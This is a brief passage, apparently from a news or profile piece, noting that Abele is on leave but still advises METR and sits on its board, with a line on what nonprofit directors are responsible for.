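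Abele remains on leave but continues to advise METR, which still lists her as a board member. Her METR profile gives no later job. A nonprofit's directors oversee its executives and share legal responsibility for how it spends its money.
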